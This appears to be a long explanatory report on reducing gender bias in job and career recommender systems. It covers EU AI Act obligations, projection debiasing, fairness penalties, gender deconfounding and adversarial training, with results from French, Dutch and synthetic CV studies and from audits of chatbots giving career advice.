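The EU AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to detect, prevent and correct bias that could lead to unlawful discrimination. Its list of high-risk uses, Annex III, covers recruitment, including targeted job adverts and the evaluation of candidates. This clearly includes tools that rank candidates for recruiters, but it is less clear whether it includes every tool that recommends vacancies to job seekers.

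These rules do not apply until 2 December 2027, because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the Act, postponed them. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Systems in use before December 2027 must comply only if their design changes significantly after that date. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change, which matters for public employment services that build their own recommenders.

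The amendment also lets more organisations process sensitive personal data to detect and correct bias, where this is strictly necessary and other data, such as synthetic data, would not work. They must delete the data once they have corrected the bias, which suits a one-off correction during training better than re-ranking that needs the data at every visit. But this permission covers what EU data protection law calls special categories, such as ethnicity, health and sexual orientation. Gender is not one of them, so a job board needs only an ordinary legal basis to record it. Whether the board may then use gender to decide which jobs a person sees is a separate question for discrimination law.

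## Removing gender from user profiles and penalising disparity

A job site can also change how its model learns, by removing gender from the embeddings that describe users or by adding a penalty during training that grows as women's and men's recommendations diverge. Islam and colleagues do both in neural fair collaborative filtering (NFCF), a method for recommending occupations and college majors. NFCF uses people's gender during training but does not need it to make a recommendation to a new user.

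### How neural fair collaborative filtering works

NFCF starts as an ordinary recommender of Facebook pages or films. A neural network takes the embeddings of a user and a page and predicts the probability ŷ that the user likes the page. Training adjusts the network and the embeddings to reduce the prediction error

L = −Σ [y ln ŷ + (1 − y) ln(1 − ŷ)]

where y is 1 if the user liked the page and 0 otherwise. For a page the user liked, a prediction of 0.9 adds 0.11 to the error and a prediction of 0.1 adds 2.30. This stage, called pre-training, gives a detailed picture of people's tastes.

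That picture includes gender, since women and men tend to like different pages. To locate the difference, the software averages the embeddings of the women and of the men, subtracts one average from the other and scales the result to a length of 1:

v = (average woman − average man) / ‖average woman − average man‖

It then subtracts the part of each user's embedding p that lies along this direction:

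p′ = p − (p · v) v

Suppose each embedding has two numbers, with the average woman at (0.5, 0.4) and the average man at (−0.5, 0.4). The gender direction is then (1, 0). Removing the component along it sets every user's first number to zero and leaves the second unchanged. A user at (0.6, 0.7) moves to (0, 0.7), and the average woman and the average man both end up at (0, 0.4).

Islam and colleagues adapted this method, projection debiasing, from work on word embeddings, where researchers had used first names to find the gender direction. A recommender has no first names among its items, so they used averages of its users' embeddings instead. They left the embeddings of pages and majors unchanged because items have no gender.

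The last stage, called fine-tuning, teaches the model to recommend majors or occupations. It keeps the trained network and the debiased user embeddings, and gives each major a new embedding that starts out random. Some gender information may survive the projection, and most computer science students in the data are men, so the model could still learn to link the two. Training therefore reduces the prediction error plus a fairness penalty:

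L + λ · max(0, ε_mean − ε₀)

Here ε_mean is epsilon averaged over all majors, ε₀ is the level the designer tolerates, and λ is the weight given to fairness. Islam and colleagues set ε₀ to zero, which pushes the model towards demographic parity, and λ to 0.1. With these values, lowering ε_mean by 0.1 offsets a 0.01 increase in prediction error. A designer who wanted only to stop the model from amplifying existing gaps could set ε₀ to the epsilon of the training data.

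### Results on film ratings and Facebook likes

Islam and colleagues tested NFCF on two datasets. In MovieLens, the model learned from film ratings and recommended one of 17 occupations. The researchers excluded people who were at school, retired or unemployed, which left 4,920 users, 3,558 of them men. The second dataset contained 5.4 million Facebook page likes and covered 169 majors. It came from a research project that users had opted into.

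The table shows results as the parts of the method are added step by step. Recall is measured over the top 10 recommendations for Facebook and the top 5 for MovieLens, where random guessing would achieve 29%.

| Version | Facebook recall | Facebook epsilon | MovieLens recall | MovieLens epsilon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained on everything together | 40.2% | 0.785 | 57.0% | 0.244 |
| Pre-training, no correction | 55.9% | 0.376 | 66.7% | 0.188 |
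| Pre-training and projection | 55.7% | 0.363 | 66.7% | 0.097 |
| Pre-training and penalty | 55.6% | 0.314 | 66.5% | 0.120 |
| Full method | 55.1% | 0.302 | 67.0% | 0.083 |

On the Facebook data, the two corrections together reduced epsilon from 0.376 to 0.302. For a typical major, this means the higher of the women's and men's rates fell from about 1.46 times the lower to about 1.35 times. Recall fell by 0.8 percentage points, or about 43 of the roughly 5,300 users in the test, a drop that could be due to chance.

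Pre-training, which limits overfitting, had a much larger effect. It accounted for about 85% of the total reduction in epsilon and raised recall by almost 16 points. A designer who ignored gender and made better use of the likes would therefore have gained most of the benefit. On MovieLens, pre-training accounted for only about a third of the reduction in epsilon, and the two corrections accounted for the rest.

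Projection alone barely changed epsilon on Facebook but roughly halved it on MovieLens, possibly because a single direction captures gender differences in taste better across 3,416 films than across 42,169 Facebook pages. Using both corrections gave the lowest epsilon on both datasets, but on Facebook nearly all of the reduction came from the penalty.

The loss of accuracy is small partly because the researchers chose the value of λ that reduced epsilon most while lowering NDCG by no more than 2% on a separate part of the data. The results therefore show how much fairness could be improved with almost no loss of accuracy, but not how much accuracy would be lost if epsilon were brought close to zero.

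NFCF's results also depend on the underlying model. When Islam and colleagues replaced its neural network with matrix factorisation, epsilon on the Facebook dataset was 0.880, compared with 0.875 for pre-trained matrix factorisation without any correction. The corrected version also had lower recall, at 29.7% against 37.2%. On MovieLens, its epsilon was much lower, at 0.122 against 0.285.

The penalty also did not work well without pre-training. On the Facebook data, a neural network with the penalty but no pre-training had an epsilon of 0.613 and a recall of 33.9%, both worse than with pre-training and no correction.

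### Which majors the model recommended

The ordinary recommender's ten most frequent first suggestions for women and its ten for men had only psychology in common. With NFCF, the two lists shared eight subjects: psychology, English literature, music, nursing, liberal arts, history, business administration and biology.

The men's and women's lists became more alike, but of the nine majors that had been only on the men's list, just one, business administration, entered the women's. Computer science, medicine, law and finance dropped out of the men's list of ten and did not enter the women's, while nursing entered the men's. This might disappoint someone who wants more women to consider computing, although the lists are closer to demographic parity than before. The ordinary recommender in this comparison had no pre-training, so the corrections may explain only part of the change.

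Islam and colleagues also report that women made up 27% of the computer science students in the Facebook data and 48% of the users whose first recommendation was computer science. Women were 62% of the users who had stated a major. If the test users had the same gender mix, men were still about 1.8 times as likely as women to get computer science as their first recommendation, compared with about 4.4 times as likely to study it in the Facebook data.

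In MovieLens, women's share of homemakers fell from 97% in the data to 50% in the recommendations. But a woman was still about 2.6 times as likely as a man to be recommended this occupation, because only 28% of the users with an occupation were women.

### What projection leaves behind

Projection makes the average woman's embedding identical to the average man's, at least for the users whose embeddings were averaged. This prevents simple methods from guessing gender. *LEACE* (2023), a paper on erasing concepts from embeddings, imposes the same condition on a language model's embeddings of short biographies. Logistic regression, which makes predictions from a weighted sum, could then guess a person's gender no better than chance.

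But two groups can have the same average and still be easy to tell apart. Suppose that after projection one of the remaining numbers is 1 for half the women, −1 for the other half and 0 for every man. The average is zero for both genders, so logistic regression would learn nothing from that number. A model that can learn the rule "far from zero means woman" would be right every time. NFCF passes its debiased embeddings to a neural network, which can learn such rules.

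Research on word embeddings had already shown that gender associations can survive debiasing. Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, examined embeddings from which earlier researchers had removed the direction between "he" and "she". They took the 1,000 words with the strongest gender association before debiasing and used software to sort them into two clusters by similarity. The clusters matched the words' original gender association 92.5% of the time, compared with 99.9% before debiasing. A non-linear classifier trained on some strongly gendered words predicted the association of others with 88.9% accuracy, down from 98.3%.

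Removing the gender direction from word embeddings hardly changes how similar most words are to one another. "Nurse" was no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it was still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". In a job recommender, a woman's embedding could likewise stay close to those of other women with similar tastes, and the model could keep recommending what those women had chosen.

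Changing the method used to find the gender direction does not remove all gender information. *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure* (2022) describes a way to find the single direction whose removal most reduces linear models' ability to predict a concept such as gender. Removing that direction from word embeddings left no gender information that a linear model could use, but two non-linear models still predicted gender with more than 90% accuracy.

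These percentages probably overstate how much gender information projection leaves behind in a recommender. Gonen and Goldberg chose the most strongly gendered words, while many users' tastes are only weakly related to their gender. Even if gender can be predicted from the embeddings, it may not affect which jobs are recommended. The fall in epsilon on MovieLens shows that projection can reduce differences in recommendations even if it doesn't remove all information about gender.

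Designers could remove more than one direction from the embeddings, but each one may contain information about what people want. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) finds that strong erasure often means removing many dimensions, which can make the embeddings less useful. In its tests, two earlier methods erased gender thoroughly but substantially damaged the remaining information.

Projection is also hard to extend beyond one characteristic. A single bias direction between the average woman and the average man would mostly reflect the largest ethnic group and might fit women in smaller groups poorly. Islam and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear how to calculate an accurate direction for several characteristics at once, and suggest training the model against a second one that tries to guess them. The penalty would need little change, because epsilon can cover combinations such as gender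 and race.

### Projection compared with two alternatives

Krause and colleagues compared projection with two other ways of removing gender from a recommender. They used matrix factorisation and a dataset of choices among 100 adult education courses in Germany. The 284 participants, 210 women and 74 men, each made 40 choices, picking one course from a random set of four each time. Because the sets were random, the data do not contain the feedback loop that distorts clicks on a real site.

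*Subtracting the average*

The simpler alternative subtracts the average woman's embedding from each woman's embedding, and the average man's from each man's. In the earlier example, the average woman is at (0.5, 0.4), so the woman at (0.6, 0.7) would move to (0.1, 0.3).

Unlike projection, this method keeps the differences among women, and among men, along the gender direction. A woman whose tastes are much more stereotypically male than other women's still gets recommendations that reflect them. The method also removes what the average woman and the average man have in common, which is the 0.4 in the example. The site has to know each user's gender to choose which average to subtract.

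*Gender deconfounding*

The other alternative, gender deconfounding, is Krause and colleagues' own. It gives the model a separate place to store the effect of gender during training, then leaves that part out when making recommendations. During training, the score of user i for course j is

score = u_i · v_j + c_j + (f_j for a woman, or m_j for a man)

The product of the embeddings u_i and v_j represents personal taste, and c_j is the course's general appeal. The terms f_j and m_j are the course's extra appeal to women and to men. After training, the software sets both terms to zero, so it can recommend courses without using anyone's gender.

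Suppose a course has a general appeal of 1.0, a female term of 0.5 and a male term of −0.5. If a woman's and a man's personal tastes each add 0.3, the course would score 1.8 for her and 0.8 for him during training. Without the gender terms, it would score 1.3 for both.

The model needs a term for each gender because using only a female term would make men the standard. A model with only that term could produce the same training scores with a general appeal of 0.5 and a female term of 1.0. Setting the term to zero would give both people 0.8, the man's score, and everyone would receive stereotypically male recommendations. With two terms and a mild penalty on large values, the model tends to divide the gap evenly between them, so the debiased score falls midway between the man's and the woman's.

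*Results of the comparison*

Krause and colleagues ran each method 100 times, and the table shows the averages. The de-biasing correlation coefficient (DCC) is 1 if the courses that one gender favoured most strongly moved furthest in the right direction.

| Method | DCC | Non-parity of scores | Average difference in rank | NDCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | – | 0.25 | 3.80 | 0.73 |
| Projection | 0.35 | 0.13 | 2.24 | 0.72 |
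| Subtracting the average | 0.72 | 0.11 | 1.82 | 0.72 |
| Gender deconfounding | 0.91 | 0.07 | 1.43 | 0.73 |

Gender deconfounding did best on every measure of bias, and the differences in accuracy were not significant. It reduced the average difference in rank by 62%, compared with 41% for projection. When the researchers read through the recommendations, they saw that gender deconfounding moved stereotypically male courses up women's lists and stereotypically female courses up men's. They saw no clear pattern like this with the other two methods.

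Projection's DCC may be low partly because it moves everyone to zero along the gender direction, and zero may not lie between the averages for women and men. If the average woman were at 0.8 and the average man at 0.2, projection would lower both. Courses that women favoured would then tend to move down men's lists as well as women's, when they should move up men's. This cannot be the whole explanation, because subtracting the average has the same flaw and scored twice as high.

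In matrix factorisation, giving women and men the same average embedding should give them the same average score for every course. Projection and subtracting the average should therefore both reduce the non-parity of scores to zero, but it remained at 0.13 with projection and 0.11 with subtraction. The most likely reason is that averages calculated from some users did not quite fit others, since the data included only 74 men. The three methods might rank differently on a larger dataset, and Krause and colleagues say that a fuller comparison would need more methods and datasets.

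Gender deconfounding also has a practical risk. When the gender terms were left on, the recommendations were significantly more biased than those of a model that was never given users' gender. A site using this method would have to make sure the terms were always off when it made recommendations.

### Tests on job data

Neither the film raters nor the people choosing evening classes were looking for work. MovieLens records people's occupations in broad categories such as "executive/managerial", but not the pay, hours or commute they would accept. The Facebook majors are closer to a real career decision, but people may have liked the pages after choosing their major. A psychology student may like pages about psychology because of her course, which would make her major easier to predict than that of a school-leaver who hasn't chosen one.

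Vladimirova and colleagues tested a fairness penalty on records of job adverts that an advertising company showed over five months. They trained a logistic regression model to predict clicks and increased the penalty's weight in steps from 0.1 to 5. The gap between the two gender groups narrowed, but the predictions fitted the actual clicks less well.

With weights of 0.5 and 1, the model even ranked the adverts people clicked slightly higher. This is weak evidence that it became more useful, because the measure hardly distinguishes good models from bad ones. Fewer than 0.7% of the records ended in a click, and a model that had learned nothing scored 0.01009, compared with 0.01017 for a much more capable one.

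The test classed people by whether they mostly looked at products for women or products for men, which only approximates gender. The penalty therefore evened out results between people with different shopping habits, and nobody could check how well those habits matched gender.

Many job sites have gender data for only some of their users. To simulate this, Vladimirova and colleagues also applied the penalty to only part of the training records. In some cases, the partial penalty still narrowed the gap without reducing overall performance.

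A penalty on the model that chooses between job adverts cannot correct an earlier decision about who sees job adverts at all. Before this company's system selected a job to show someone, it selected whether to show them a job advert or one for something else, such as clothes. People with a female profile made up half the users in the dataset but received 40% of the job adverts.

*Newer methods*

Several newer recommenders represent their data as a graph, in which users and items are points and each click or rating is a link. A user's embedding draws on those of other users linked to the same items, so gender patterns can spread along the links. *Improving Recommendation Fairness via Graph Structure and Representation Augmentation* (2025) changes both the links and the user embeddings to counter this. In plots of MovieLens users, an ordinary model clearly separated women from men. An earlier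 debiasing method mixed the genders but blurred the groups of users with similar tastes. The new method mixed the genders and kept those groups visible, which is encouraging, although the plots are based on film ratings rather than job data.

*OKRA* (Schellingerhout, Barile and Tintarev, 2025) describes a graph-based job recommender that suggests vacancies to candidates and candidates to employers. It was substantially more accurate than six other systems on two datasets. The fairness test compared urban with rural areas rather than women with men, and the systems favoured candidates and vacancies in cities.

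Causal methods start from a diagram of which factors influence which, such as gender influencing education and education influencing the jobs a person can do. *Causal Synthetic Data Generation in Recruitment* (2025) uses diagrams drawn up with experts to generate artificial recruitment records with a chosen amount of bias. Adding bias to the records made a ranking model more or less fair depending on the case, and the effect was larger when the biased features had more weight. Because researchers know how much bias the records contain, they can use them to test whether a method such as projection removes it. Generating the records doesn't itself remove bias from a recommender.

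Making women's and men's embeddings alike may also leave other kinds of bias in place. *Mitigating Gender Bias in Job Ranking Systems Using Job Advertisement Neutrality* (2025) notes that such methods can make a job-ranking system ignore gender but still leave it more accurate for one gender than the other. The paper instead proposes a method that identifies gendered words in each job advert, gives the advert a neutrality score and uses that score to re-rank the results. In the paper's tests, this made the rankings fairer and sometimes more accurate.

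## Training against a model that guesses gender

Projection removes the gender information that a simple model can use, but a neural network may still find more. Adversarial debiasing adds such a network, called the adversary, to the training. The adversary guesses people's gender from the recommender's embeddings, and the training penalises the recommender when the guesses are accurate.

### How the two models train together

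In MUSE, the French recommender, an encoder turns the information about a person and a vacancy into an embedding. A scoring network then uses the embedding to predict the probability that the vacancy leads to a hire. Ordinary training reduces the prediction error L_rec, which has the same formula as in neural fair collaborative filtering, with hires in place of likes. The adversary receives only the embedding and predicts the probability ĝ that the person is a woman. Its error has the same form, with g equal to 1 for a woman and 0 for a man:

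L_adv = −Σ [g ln ĝ + (1 − g) ln(1 − ĝ)]

The adversary's training reduces L_adv, while the recommender's training now reduces

L_rec − λ · L_adv

Because of the minus sign, the total error falls when the embeddings make gender harder to guess, and the weight λ sets how much this counts. Suppose the adversary gives a probability of 0.9 that a female user is a woman, an error of 0.11. If a change to the encoder lowered that probability to 0.5, the adversary's error would rise to 0.69. With λ at 0.1, the change lowers the total error if it adds less than 0.058 to the recommender's own error.

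Bied and colleagues, who tried the method on MUSE, alternated between two steps:

1. Keep the recommender fixed and adjust the adversary so that it guesses gender better.
2. Keep the adversary fixed and adjust the recommender to reduce the combined error.

If there are equal numbers of women and men, the adversary ideally ends up guessing correctly half the time. Reducing its accuracy further would achieve nothing, because an adversary that was wrong 90% of the time could become right 90% of the time by reversing its answers. After training, the designers discard the adversary, so the finished system doesn't need data on anyone's gender.

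Many systems combine the two steps using a gradient reversal layer between the encoder and the adversary. The layer passes embeddings to the adversary unchanged. During training, the adjustments that would improve the adversary's guesses pass back through the layer, which multiplies them by −λ before they reach the encoder. As the adversary is trained to guess gender better, the encoder is therefore adjusted to make gender harder to guess.

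A larger weight λ makes the encoder discard more useful information to hide gender, and accuracy can drop suddenly. In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, Elazar and Goldberg (2018) trained a network to predict whether tweets were positive or negative while an adversary tried to predict the writer's race. The network's accuracy was 67% without an adversary, 64–66% with weights from 0.5 to 3, and no better than chance at a weight of 5.

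### Dutch CVs and the pay gap

Rus and colleagues tested adversarial debiasing on vacancies and CVs from the Dutch company DPG Recruitment. They used 904,576 CVs after leaving out the 68% that had missing data or an ambiguous first name. They inferred gender from first names, then removed names, dates, addresses, contact details and company names from the texts. A language model trained on the vacancies gave each word an embedding of 300 numbers, and they represented each CV or vacancy by the average of its words' embeddings.

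A model could still easily predict gender from these anonymised CVs, with an AUC of 0.94. The AUC is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen woman a higher probability of being a woman than it gives a randomly chosen man. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

For the pay test, the researchers matched each of 10,000 CVs to the nearest of 23,501 vacancies with a stated salary. They compared the original embeddings with two debiased versions. One came from texts in which they had replaced gendered words, such as "man" and "woman", with neutral ones. The other came from adversarial training, averaged over five runs.

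| | Original | Words replaced | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC for predicting gender | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.82 |
| Women's average hourly pay | €25.28 | €25.19 | €27.06 |
| Men's average hourly pay | €26.09 | €26.14 | €27.15 |
| Average pay gap per year | €1,680 | €1,900 | €180 |
| Gap in median hourly pay | €0.22 | €0.67 | €0.33 |
| Share of people's chosen industries identified | 37% | 38% | 21% |

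Replacing words widened the pay gap slightly, though the change may be due to chance. The list covered only six English word pairs and five Dutch ones, and Rus and colleagues doubt that anyone could compile a complete list. Simple replacement can also change the wrong words. The Dutch *zijn*, which was on the list, means both "his" and "to be".

Adversarial training reduced the gap to €180, which was no longer statistically significant. The average pay of the matched jobs rose for both men and women.

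The gap in median hourly pay between women's matches and men's, however, grew from €0.22 to €0.33. The average gap probably closed because more women were matched with very well-paid vacancies.

The pay gap between women's and men's matches narrowed in 16 of the 21 industries, by an average of €2,160 a year. In law, for example, it fell from €3.90 an hour to €0.19. It grew in the other five, by an average of €780 a year. In four of these, the women's jobs ended up paying more than the men's. In the fifth, education and research, women's matches went from paying €1.39 an hour more than men's to paying €1.41 less.

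Adversarial training did little to reduce gender segregation between industries. Rus and colleagues also trained a model to predict which industries people were interested in. With the original embeddings, the share of women it assigned to administration was 26.7 percentage points higher than the share of men, and adversarial training reduced this only to 26.0. In technology, where men were in the majority, the gap fell from 16.5 points to 15.3.

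*What the matches lost*

The researchers had no records of which vacancies suited which people, so they could not check whether the matches were good. Matching CVs to vacancies at random would also have closed the pay gap.

Rus and colleagues trained the embeddings to predict people's chosen industries and to hide gender, giving both aims equal weight. The accuracy of the industry predictions fell only from 90% to 89%, and they take this as a sign that the embeddings kept the important information. But people chose an average of only 2.3 of the 21 industries, so a model that answered "no" for every industry would also have been right about 89% of the time.

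The true positive rate, the share of people's chosen industries that the model identified, is more informative. It fell from 37% to 21%, and for law from 45% to 9%. Rus and colleagues accept that the recommendations probably became less accurate too.

### Why removing words worked better on synthetic CVs

Removing gendered words worked much better in two studies of FairCVdb, a set of 24,000 synthetic CVs. Each CV has a fair score, based on qualifications, and a second score biased against women. Researchers can train a model on the biased scores and check it against the fair ones, which is rarely possible with real hiring records. The models in both studies scored applicants for recruiters, so the results are only indirect evidence about recommending jobs.

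*Addressing Bias in LLMs* (Peña, Fierrez and colleagues, 2025) compared adversarial training with a method that finds the words that most affect a model's scores and removes those linked to gender. The removed words included pronouns, "husband", "children" and "family". The table shows results for a model based on BERT, a language model.

| Training on biased scores | Women among the top 500 | Share of the best 500 candidates found |
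|---|---|---|
| No correction | 31% | 71% |
| Gendered words removed | 49% | 75% |
| Adversarial training | 46% | 83% |

Both methods made the model fairer and more accurate. This was possible because the biased scores were wrong by design and the fair scores didn't depend on gender, so hiding gender mostly removed errors. In real job data, however, gender is correlated with the jobs people want and are qualified for.

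Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys (2026), in *Evaluating and Mitigating Gender Bias in Pre-trained Embeddings for ML-based Recruitment*, repeated the comparison with nine embedding models. They conclude that removing words makes scoring fairer than adversarial training does, and that the two work best together.

The reported results are mixed. With the RoBERTa model and no correction, the top 100 included 90% of the men who belonged there but only 35% of the women. Adversarial training raised the women's figure to 69% and left the men's at 90%. Removing words gave 67% for women and 80% for men. This gap was smaller than with adversarial training, but only because the model missed more of the qualified men. Adversarial training found a larger share of the best candidates, averaged over women and men, than removing words did for six of the nine embedding models.

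Using both methods together gave mixed results. With RoBERTa, it widened the gap from 13 percentage points to 25 compared with removing words alone.

Names had already been removed from the Dutch CVs, so replacing a few pronouns and nouns made little difference. The synthetic CVs contained biographies full of names, pronouns and titles. Removing these reduced the accuracy of gender predictions from 97–99% to 75–80%, depending on the embedding model. The remaining clues came from less obvious wording that a short list of words to remove would not cover.

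### The experiment on MUSE

Bied and colleagues had a record of the jobs people took, which the Dutch study lacked. They applied adversarial training to the second step of MUSE, which ranks the 1,000 vacancies that the first step selects. The table shows the results for people who found work. The gender gaps are raw differences between men's and women's first recommendations, among people with enough counterparts of the other gender.

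| Weight λ | Recall at 20 | Adversary's accuracy | Pay gap | Gap in male-dominated occupations | Gap in weekly hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no adversary) | 35.1% | – | 1.2% | 23.6 points | 1.9 |
| 0.001 | 34.6% | 85% | 0.1% | 4.5 points | 0.4 |
| 0.01 | 34.6% | 78% | 0.1% | 4.4 points | 0.3 |
| 0.1 | 34.2% | 57% | 0.1% | 4.5 points | 0.3 |
| 1 | 33.5% | 53% | 0.1% | 4.7 points | 0.3 |

At the strongest setting, recall at 20 fell by 1.6 percentage points. Of the 41,787 people in the test who found work, about 670 fewer had their eventual job among their top 20 recommendations. Recall fell slightly more for women than for men, by 1.8 points against 1.3, though MUSE remained more accurate for women.

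The weakest penalty achieved almost all of the reduction in the gaps. Making it a thousand times stronger lowered recall by another 1.1 points and hardly changed the gaps. The weakest penalty was therefore clearly the best of those tested, and an even weaker one might have done as well.

Surprisingly, the gaps shrank this much even though the adversary could still guess gender 85% of the time. The penalty may first have changed the parts of the embeddings that most affected the ranking, leaving gender detectable in the other parts. A designer who judged progress by the adversary's accuracy would have kept increasing the penalty for almost no benefit.

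Some gaps remained at every setting. Women's first recommendation was still about one percentage point less likely than men's to be a permanent job, down from five points before. The first step of MUSE may be partly responsible, because the adversary did not influence which 1,000 vacancies that step selected.

### Search criteria that reveal gender

Adversarial training removes information linked to gender, even when that information is something the person asked for. In the earlier invented example, 60% of women and 20% of men wanted part-time work. An adversary given only this preference could guess "woman" for everyone who wanted part-time work and "man" for everyone else. With equal numbers of women and men, it would be right 70% of the time. To reduce that accuracy to 50%, the encoder would have to drop people's preferred hours, so the system could no longer identify who wanted part-time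 work.

Something similar probably happened in MUSE, where search criteria and qualifications explained most of the original gap of 1.9 weekly hours. Adversarial training reduced the total gap to about 0.3 hours, so it must have removed much of the explained part too.

Before this training, women's recommendations also met slightly fewer of their stated criteria than men's did. This difference almost disappeared, but that may have been because the recommendations fitted men less well. Bied and colleagues warn that people may ignore jobs too far from what they are looking for, in which case the recommendations get worse and the labour market stays as unequal as before.

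They leave for later work a version that would remove only the differences between men and women with the same search criteria. One approach would be to give the adversary those criteria as well, and penalise the recommender only for how much its embeddings improve the adversary's guess. The recommender could then still show part-time jobs to a woman who asked for them.

### When the adversary fails

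Gender information may remain in a network even when the adversary guesses no better than chance. Elazar and Goldberg tested this by freezing the trained network and training a new model, which they call an attacker, to guess race from the frozen network's embeddings. The adversary had been right 49% of the time, but the attacker, with the same design and data, was right 56% of the time, and 60% on new tweets.

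In another of their tests, an attacker could guess the writer's gender 60.1% of the time without adversarial training and 58.5% of the time with it. The adversary used in training had an accuracy close to chance (50%), which would have wrongly suggested that the gender information had been removed.

A likely reason is that the embeddings keep changing while the adversary trains, so it is always slightly out of date, whereas an attacker can study fixed embeddings. Elazar and Goldberg also found that rare words tended to keep more information about race, perhaps because training adjusts them less often. Rare job titles and qualifications might likewise keep more information about gender in a job recommender.

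Using five adversaries at once lowered the attacker's accuracy at guessing gender to 54%, but with ten the network could not learn its main task.

The problem also affects collaborative filtering. In *Unlearning Protected User Attributes in Recommendations with Adversarial Training*, Ganhör, Penz and colleagues (2022) tested attackers on film and music recommenders. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the shares of women and men whose gender the attacker guessed correctly. Adversarial training reduced it from 71% to 57% for films and from 72% to 61% for music. As the researchers increased the penalty, the adversary's accuracy fell and then levelled off, but the attacker's was always higher.

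Recall at 10 for films fell from 59.6% to 56.9% with Ganhör and colleagues' debiased model. The drop probably came from the model's longer training rather than the adversary, since an ordinary model trained for just as long scored 56.6%.

The 53% in the MUSE experiment is the accuracy of the adversary used in training, so a new attacker might well do better. For job seekers, though, the recommendations matter more than the embeddings. In both the Dutch and the French tests, the average pay gap nearly disappeared while gender remained easy to predict. Designers therefore need to measure the gaps in the recommended jobs directly. If they promise users that the system hides their gender, they also need to test it with an attacker.

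### Testing one person at a time

Few developers of job-matching software have tried any of these methods. *ConFit v2* (2025) describes a system that matches CVs with jobs. Its developers removed gender and other sensitive information from their data but still found gender disparities in the trained model. The paper advises against using the system in practice without debiasing, and notes that there is little research on bias in such systems.

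Newer work on recruitment checks whether gender cues affect the result for a particular person, which an average gap cannot show. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) describes a method that neutralises the gender proxies in one application, scores it again and checks whether the decision changes. An auditor only needs to submit applications to the software and does not need access to its embeddings or training data.

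*A Taxonomy-Driven Synthetic Dataset for Retrieval Effectiveness and Fairness Evaluation in Hiring* (2026) provides pairs of freelancer profiles for similar tests. The profiles in each pair have the same skills and experience but differ in pronouns, gendered job titles and grammatical endings. This covers more than the Dutch word list did, which matters in languages where adjectives and job titles change with gender. But the pairs do not vary names, career gaps or occupational stereotypes, so a system could treat both profiles identically and still use them as proxies for gender.

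## Language models as career advisers

Instead of searching a job board, a job seeker can ask a chatbot such as ChatGPT which jobs would suit her. These chatbots run on large language models, which learn to predict the next word by training on vast amounts of text. Developers then train the models further, partly to make their answers more helpful and less biased.

A chatbot can suggest a job without interaction data, such as records of who applied for which vacancy. Its links between gender and occupations come instead from the text it learned from and from later training. It tends to suggest kinds of work rather than particular vacancies, and it rarely receives data on what the person did next, so researchers have few hires to use in checking its accuracy.

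Language models first learn from ordinary text, which mentions many female nurses and male engineers, but later training may overcorrect for this. In *Auditing large language models*, Gaebler, Goel and colleagues found that models slightly favoured women when rating job applications. They suspect that developers' efforts to correct bias caused this, but have not established it.

### How a chatbot picks up a person's gender

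Some users state their gender, and many others reveal it through a name or pronoun. *Do LLMs have a Gender (Entropy) Bias?* (2025) gives an example in which Meta's Llama 3 suggested further study to a "boy" and a "girl" who both had a master's degree in computer science. The two lists differed, though neither was clearly worse. The boy's began with a business degree, which the model recommended as a route to leadership roles, and the girl's began with data science and artificial intelligence.

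Leaving out a name and pronouns may not hide a user's gender from a chatbot, because writing style may be enough to reveal it. Dunham (2026) reports in *AI tools may make women sound less sophisticated at work* that researchers at Johns Hopkins University found that chatbots gave less formal and less complex replies to language typical of women. This finding concerns the style of the replies, not the jobs suggested.

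Some chatbots also remember earlier conversations. If a woman once asked about maternity leave, the chatbot could take that into account when she asks for career ideas months later. *Tailored to you* (2026) describes an experiment in which a chatbot had access to personal details about its users and was instructed to use only the relevant ones. For career advice, for example, it was supposed to consider a user's mathematics degree but not their Buddhism. It was also instructed to personalise its answers subtly, without announcing what information it had. Users of such a system would find it hard to tell which details had shaped the advice.

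### The standard test and its weaknesses

Most studies use a counterfactual test, in which requests to a chatbot differ only in the gender cue. Researchers send each request many times because a chatbot can answer the same question differently each time. They also try to fix everything else that might affect the answer. For a test of salary advice, *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias* (2025) specified the city (Denver) and the year (2024).

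The gender bias measured in a model can depend on how the prompt indicates gender. In a hiring test, *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that two models produced pay gaps about twice as large when pronouns indicated gender as when names did. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) suggests that the wording of the task may even determine which gender a model favours. A single prompt is therefore weak evidence about how a model treats women in general.

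Researchers usually run the test in a fresh session, while many real users have a long history with their chatbot. *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations* (2025) argues that such tests miss the effects of personalisation. For that study, ChatGPT users pasted a set of questions into their own accounts, which is closer to everyday use. But real users differ in much more than gender, so it is harder to tell what caused a difference in the answers they get.

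Companies replace their models every few months, so a finding about one version may not hold for the next.

### What models suggest to women and men

In an early test, Salinas and colleagues (2023) found that ChatGPT and an early Llama model tended to recommend secretarial work to women (cited in *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*, 2026).

Newer models have given mixed results. *Gender Bias in Generative AI-assisted Recruitment Processes* tested GPT-5 in August and September 2025 on profiles of 24 fictitious Italian graduates under 35, half of them women. The researchers gave the model each person's gender, age, experience level and broad field of work, and asked it for one ideal job, the job's industry and three adjectives describing the person. They sent each prompt three times, for a total of 72 answers.

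| GPT-5's answers | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs in human resources | 5 | 1 |
| Jobs in operations, technical work and manufacturing | 3 | 6 |
| Jobs in product development, data and research | 12 | 12 |
| Adjectives about relationships and emotions, such as "empathetic" | 27 | 11 |
| Adjectives about leadership, such as "ambitious" | 13 | 25 |
| Adjectives about practicality and reliability, such as "determined" | 21 | 37 |

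The lack of a significant difference in jobs is only weak evidence that GPT-5 suggests jobs fairly, because the sample was too small to detect anything but a very large gap. Even if the model had suggested human resources to five women and no men, chance alone would produce a split that uneven about 5% of the time. The researchers had three times as many data points for the adjectives, which did differ significantly.

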